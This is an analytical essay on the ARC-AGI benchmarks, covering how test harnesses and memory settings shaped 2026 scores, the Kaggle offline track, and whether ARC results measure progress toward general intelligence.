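How much these scores show depends on the test setup, which ARC Prize's results page doesn't give for any of the three. If Inkling scored 2.55% in the Standard harness, that score says little about what the model could do with its memory intact, because Astra's score at low effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0% when ARC Prize changed the harness. If Inkling already had a comparable adapter, the gap between its two scores would be much better evidence of a missing ability. Sol is a clearer case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness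 and only 38.3% on the public games even with the two settings.

### The offline competition

The 2026 Kaggle contest had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which teams ran models without internet access. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prizes for the best open-source entries at the end of June. Tufa Labs, whose StochasticGoose had won the 2025 preview, came first with The Duck. In this entry, Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small downloadable model, plays by writing and running Python code. The model can view the screen as a picture, as text, or one region at a time. When the history gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages, as the Standard harness does. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools, and credited most of its progress to better models and the use of images.

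The second and third entries both used Google's Gemma-4-31B. The model received images of the game and chose its moves without writing code, while keeping a running record of its reflections. The third entry could also generate and score several candidate moves, but this and its other extra features were turned off in its best run.

All three winners of the September milestone built on The Duck, according to Lencevicius. He also cites a competitor who checked the code and reported that the model never received its earlier reasoning, although The Duck was set to keep it. Another competitor added features to a version of The Duck one at a time and found that almost none of them improved the score.

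Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the track with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed. Other teams did well with different kinds of memory. Frieder's system, for example, stored confirmed rules in files and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

The winning score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, but it isn't evidence that a small model had overtaken Astra, because teams had prepared their entries for this kind of game. It is better evidence against ARC Prize's claim from March that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, since the final games were private and the entries still completed much of the set. The contest didn't test whether these harnesses would help with anything other than turn-based games on a small grid.

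### Whether memory is part of what is tested

OpenAI argues that a model's memory is part of the system being tested. It trains its models to reason privately and retains that reasoning in its own products, so a harness that deletes it measures a system nobody would choose to use. The comparison with people supports this argument. Participants in ARC Prize's study could remember their thinking from one move to the next, and no one has measured how people would do if they had to rely on written notes after every move. The human baseline is therefore a doubtful comparison for a Standard score.

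ARC Prize's own rules also support this conclusion. In its March paper, ARC Prize accepted anything that a company runs behind a general-purpose interface, and predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would eventually move behind such interfaces. Retained reasoning and compaction are ideas of that kind. They contain no information about the games, and OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark.

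ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game. Each model has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to handle. Deciding what to record is a real ability, and models can be poor at it. In a simpler experiment, Lencevicius showed a low-cost OpenAI model a fact it would need later, then removed the turn containing it. When the model couldn't look the fact up again, it answered correctly 7.5% of the time. Inviting it to take notes raised this to 28.5%. The model recorded the fact in only 21.5% of cases, but used it correctly in all of them.

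Even when models share an interface, the comparison may be unfair. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, but Astra's best score is 100% and Fable's is 97.7%. The Standard ranking may partly reflect how much each company's models write in their visible replies, which has little to do with how well they learn a game. Adapter scores are also hard to interpret, because a high score could come from a better model or a better way of managing its history, and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning the adapter preserves.

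ARC Prize now reports both scores. The adapter score is better for comparing a complete AI system with a person, because the adapter lets the system remember its earlier thoughts, as a person can. The Standard score is more useful for measuring how well a model performs when it has to choose what to remember, but a low score isn't enough to show that the model failed to learn the rules.

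## What the scores have been taken to show about progress toward AGI

Chollet and ARC Prize have drawn conclusions about AGI from every version of the ARC test. The conclusions they drew from low scores often proved wrong within months. Their conclusions from high scores have held up better, but were also more cautious.

### The claim that progress had stalled

In June 2024, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 34%, up from about 20% in 2020. ARC Prize (2024) announced its first competition with the words "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It argued that language models memorise patterns of reasoning and apply them to similar cases, so more training data would raise their scores on most benchmarks without enabling them to learn new skills. That, it said, would require systems that learn at test time. ARC Prize also warned that regulators were considering limits on research because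 they wrongly believed AGI was imminent.

The claim about scale has held up fairly well. o3 scored 75.7% that December, but OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The claim that progress had stalled, however, was wrong within six months. The scores implied a stall only if no other test mattered, and ARC Prize did call ARC-AGI-1 the only evaluation that measures general intelligence.

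Chollet also said in 2024 that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. The competition announcement included similar complaints that leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and that language models had drawn researchers away from other approaches. No benchmark can test Chollet's claim, because nobody can observe the research that would otherwise have happened. The claim is harder to defend now that later language models have reached the top of all three of his tests.

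### o3 as a new kind of system

The second conclusion was that reasoning models differ in kind from earlier language models. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the moment in late 2024 when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". *ARC Prize 2025* described the new reasoning methods as being as important as the invention of the transformer.

There is good evidence that AI models improved in an important way in 2024. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 and o3 scored 75.7% in the same year, and reasoning models went on to do much better than their predecessors at programming and mathematics. But ARC-AGI-1 was not the only benchmark to show the change, and a mathematics exam showed it earlier. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for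 GPT-4o. The preview version of o1 scored just 18% on ARC-AGI-1, four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scores on that benchmark gave little sign of the change until o3's result in December.

According to *ARC Prize 2025*, reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training data cover the subject and something can check their answers. Programming and competition mathematics meet both conditions. ARC Prize considered this dependence on training data a basic difference from people, whose ability to reason supposedly doesn't depend on what they know.

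The contrast between AI systems and people is exaggerated. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people get it wrong, but most get it right when the same puzzle is about checking whether drinkers are old enough for alcohol. Human reasoning also depends on familiar content, so people and AI systems may differ only in degree.

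### Scores below 1%

The leading models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, which ARC Prize attributed to weaknesses in reasoning, exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. *ARC-AGI-3* described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "still well outside our reach". The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained the scores by saying that the benchmark "strips away" the models' "biggest advantages".

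Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same Standard harness. The earlier low scores were reasonably accurate for the spring's models in that setup, but they poorly predicted what language models could learn to do.

Alberto came closer in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, he noted that extending the trend would put saturation at the end of the year, and it came about two months later. He also thought that reaching 50% now depended more on memory and planning than on greater intelligence, because Sol usually worked out a game's mechanics but then failed to turn them into a long plan. That fits OpenAI's later finding that keeping the model's reasoning between moves tripled its public score.

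Alberto was less accurate about people, who he said "reliably score >90%". OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%, even on the easier public games. Alberto's figure was about twice that, which accounts for much of the apparent gap between Sol and an ordinary person.

### Saturation without AGI

In September, ARC Prize described Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. It pointed out that the games, unlike most of the world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. It also noted that it had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. This reading is reasonable because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, and 55 games on a small grid are a tiny sample of those skills.

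The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models work only on subjects their training data cover, because ARC Prize had designed the private games to differ from the public ones and from existing video games. One could reply that Astra's training must have covered such games, perhaps through large numbers of generated ones. But if every success counts as proof of coverage, no result could contradict the idea. To test it, someone would have to specify in advance which subjects a model's training doesn't cover.

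### Chollet's forecasts

Chollet has predicted the results of his own tests with mixed success. In ARC Prize's report on o3, he expected the model to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a great deal of computing. He was right, as the released o3 scored 3% at medium effort. He also said a smart person could score over 95% without training, but the average person ARC Prize later tested scored 75%. ARC Prize also wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than AI at the games in ARC-AGI-3.

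In 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, which would mean around 2030. He said he changed it because models with some real ability to adapt had arrived, so the o3 result affected his forecast as well as his description of current systems.

AI models have reached high scores on each new version of ARC-AGI faster than on the last. It took five years for a model to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and six months on ARC-AGI-3. These times don't convert directly into a date for AGI, because the tests differ in difficulty and companies paid little attention to ARC before 2024. But they are a good reason not to take a low score on a new version as evidence that it will stay hard for AI for long.

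### Whether the scores track general ability

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that ARC scores measure general ability. According to OpenAI, the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. Yet it scored 7.8% on a set of ARC games that members of the public had finished in minutes.

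OpenAI also mentions that Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is weaker evidence of learning from scratch than it sounds, because the game is a sequel and its cards explain in words what they do. It does show that Sol could play some unfamiliar games over many moves when its software kept track of what Sol had done.

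ARC Prize's theory is consistent with this contrast. Mathematics meets both of its conditions for automation, because it has a huge literature and proofs can be checked, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions. On this view, ARC-AGI-3 detected a real weakness that mathematics benchmarks missed. OpenAI blamed the harness for the low score, but Sol stayed below the estimated human average even with OpenAI's own settings. Sol was probably worse at these games than at mathematics, though by much less than the 7.8% score would imply.

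After Astra's success, ARC Prize proposed a closer link between the games and mathematics. According to Faisal, it pointed to two proofs by AI in late 2026, one on the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and one of the Riemann hypothesis. It said the proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring. That is plausible, but ARC Prize made the connection after seeing the results. If the abilities are the same, a model that could prove the cycle double cover conjecture should already have had many of them.

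Results from mathematicians suggest that tests of finding simple rules and tests of research measure different things. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave five systems 24 hours in October to solve ten problems without human help. Astra solved seven, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous round. ARC-AGI-3 scores had risen far more steeply over the summer. A system built on Kimi K3 solved none, although the model itself had answered 90.5% of the easier scrambled-alphabet problems in the test by Long and colleagues. Ten problems are too few for precise comparisons, but a model that is good at finding simple rules evidently isn't always good at research.

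How easy a task is for people can also be almost unrelated to how much it costs to run a model on it. Astra's ten answers for First Proof cost $36 in total, while its best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $342 per game.

Psychologists infer general intelligence in people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac applied the same method to 591 language models and found a strong general factor in their scores on 12 tests. They doubted that this factor should be called intelligence, because higher-scoring models might simply have learned more of everything. The tests were ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and did not include ARC puzzles.

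Seven models from 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rank in almost the same order on each (GPT-6.2, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The rank correlation is 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. A model's scores on the two tests can still differ widely. GPT-5.6 is in the middle of both lists, but it scored 92.5% on one test and 7.8% on the other. The sample is also small, and the test setups differ.

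Benchmark scores can also correlate without measuring the same ability, because nearly all of them increase with a model's release date. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate for a similar reason, since both increase with age. A more useful study would compare models released at about the same time and test whether ARC scores predict success on new tasks better than other benchmarks do. No such study appears to have been published, so the claim that ARC tracks general ability better than other benchmarks rests mainly on Chollet's theory and the example of o3.

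Scores are even weaker evidence of progress toward AGI when systems are built for the test. The Decoder reported that when an observer objected that Poetiq's ARC-AGI-2 solver might not transfer to real-world uses, Poetiq agreed that the solver was specialised but said the system behind it was general. Readers could not tell from the ARC score which description mattered more.

### Other ways to define and measure AGI

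OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls this kind of definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, since developers can give a system skill at known jobs by training it on data. According to The Decoder, Chollet has compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

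Measures of useful work have an advantage over ARC because their tasks clearly matter. For its 2025 GDPval benchmark, OpenAI took tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which was which. Such a test doesn't measure rule learning separately. Rule learning helps the score only where a job requires it, and a model that already knows the job may not need it. This suits someone planning for changes in employment, but not someone asking how AI would cope with a job that doesn't exist yet, which would depend mainly on learning new rules.

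Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that rates performance and generality separately. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. To count as general, it must do this across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that had learned every skill in advance but couldn't learn new ones could therefore rank high on the scale, but not at the top.

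*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Rule learning falls mainly under one ability, "on-the-spot reasoning", so a perfect ARC solver could gain at most 10 points from it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that ARC can't detect because every puzzle or game starts afresh. This omission matters for ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, which is based on acquiring skills, because people usually retain the skills they acquire.

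The equal weights are a convention, and someone who thinks learning matters more than speed or hearing could reasonably choose others. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also lists ten abilities, including learning, reasoning and problem solving, and recommends comparing AI with a broad sample of adults on each. Rule learning would contribute to several of them. Because the framework produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, a high score on one ability is less likely to be taken as evidence of the others.

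These approaches differ mainly in whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A system that knows a vast amount but learns slowly may rate highly on a measure of useful work, while a profile would show both traits and Chollet's definition would give it a lower rating. Sol in July 2026 was roughly such a system. Which measure to use depends on what one wants to predict, and ARC has the best claim to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks with few examples.

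### Whether the goalposts have moved

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time AI has caught up with the last one, which invites the charge that it moves the goalposts. It replies that the tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the tests have to change because that gap is "definitionally a moving target". In December 2024, Chollet said the process would end, and AGI would have arrived, when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

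The charge is unfair in one respect. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, and ARC Prize's staff began work on ARC-AGI-2 years before anyone solved ARC-AGI-1. In the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote that he had spent the year repeating that ARC wasn't "an acid test for AGI". Passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient.

ARC Prize has changed its account of what AI lacks. In June 2024 it named the ability to learn anything new at test time, in March 2026 efficient exploration and planning, and by December 2026 invention. AI may have been closing one important gap after another, or each test may have measured whatever the models of the time happened to do badly. Both are probably true to some extent, but the scores alone can't show how much each explains the change.

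ARC Prize's claims for a test have also become more modest after AI passed it. In January 2025, a few weeks after the o3 result, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He wrote that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt. But about a sixth of the people in H-ARC's evaluation group solved none of the tasks they tried, and it is more likely that many of them were bored, hurried or bad at grid puzzles than that they were almost unable to adapt. A model can also fail for reasons other than a lack of general intelligence.

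A reader of Alberto's article defended the tests as attempts at falsification. On this view, a failure refutes the claim that a model has human-level intelligence, but even a score of 100% confirms nothing, because developers can prepare a model with similar games. The position is consistent, but it implies that a rise from 0.5% to 99.9% can't be evidence of progress, which ARC Prize would not want to concede. It also requires that failures come from the model and not from the test setup, and Sol's failures came partly from the setup.

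Chollet's condition for AGI would be very difficult to meet, even for a system as general as a person. Suppose a person and an AI system each solve 95% of 10,000 puzzles, and their failures are unrelated. The AI system fails 500 puzzles, and the person solves 475 of those. On a test made up of those 475, the person would score 100% and the AI system 0%, although they are equally good at the full set. A test made up of the puzzles that only the AI system solved would give the opposite result. ARC Prize's stated design principle is "Easy for humans, hard for AI", so the existence of a new test on which AI does badly isn't strong evidence that AI is less general.

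A fairer test of the programme would fix the method of creating tasks before anyone saw how AI did on them, and would use the average person's performance as the human standard instead of requiring only that at least two people had solved each task. If leading models matched people on several unseen sets of tasks made this way, including kinds of task the models' developers had not expected, it would be hard to argue that a large gap in learning ability remained. If models that had saturated the ARC tests did much worse than people on those sets, that would be evidence against the claim that ARC scores measure progress in adapting to new things. ARC Prize has not committed to either conclusion.

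### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize also said it was considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

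The aim follows from the limits of ARC-AGI-3, where a designer chose the goal of every game and the player has only to discover it. In the mathematical proofs of 2026, too, people had already stated the problems. ARC Prize concluded that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. That would leave deciding which problem is worth solving, or thinking of a concept that makes it solvable. Newton, for example, had to think of describing motion with equations before he could solve them.

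Tests of original ideas will be hard to design with the strengths of the earlier tests, which could check whether a grid was right or a game was finished, because a new idea has no correct answer to compare it with. If judges decide what counts as original, the score depends partly on their opinions. If a computer decides, by measuring how short a program is or how fast a machine runs, the task has a fixed goal again, and developers could direct a long search at it, as they did with the grid puzzles.

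The human baseline may be a bigger problem. ARC Prize has always tested AI on tasks that members of the public can do without training, but few people ever produce a new scientific theory. The test could require smaller inventions, such as a new game or an unusual use for a tool, but ordinary people come up with these all the time, and language models may already be good at them. If it requires more than that, most people will fail too, and a low score will no longer distinguish AI from humans.
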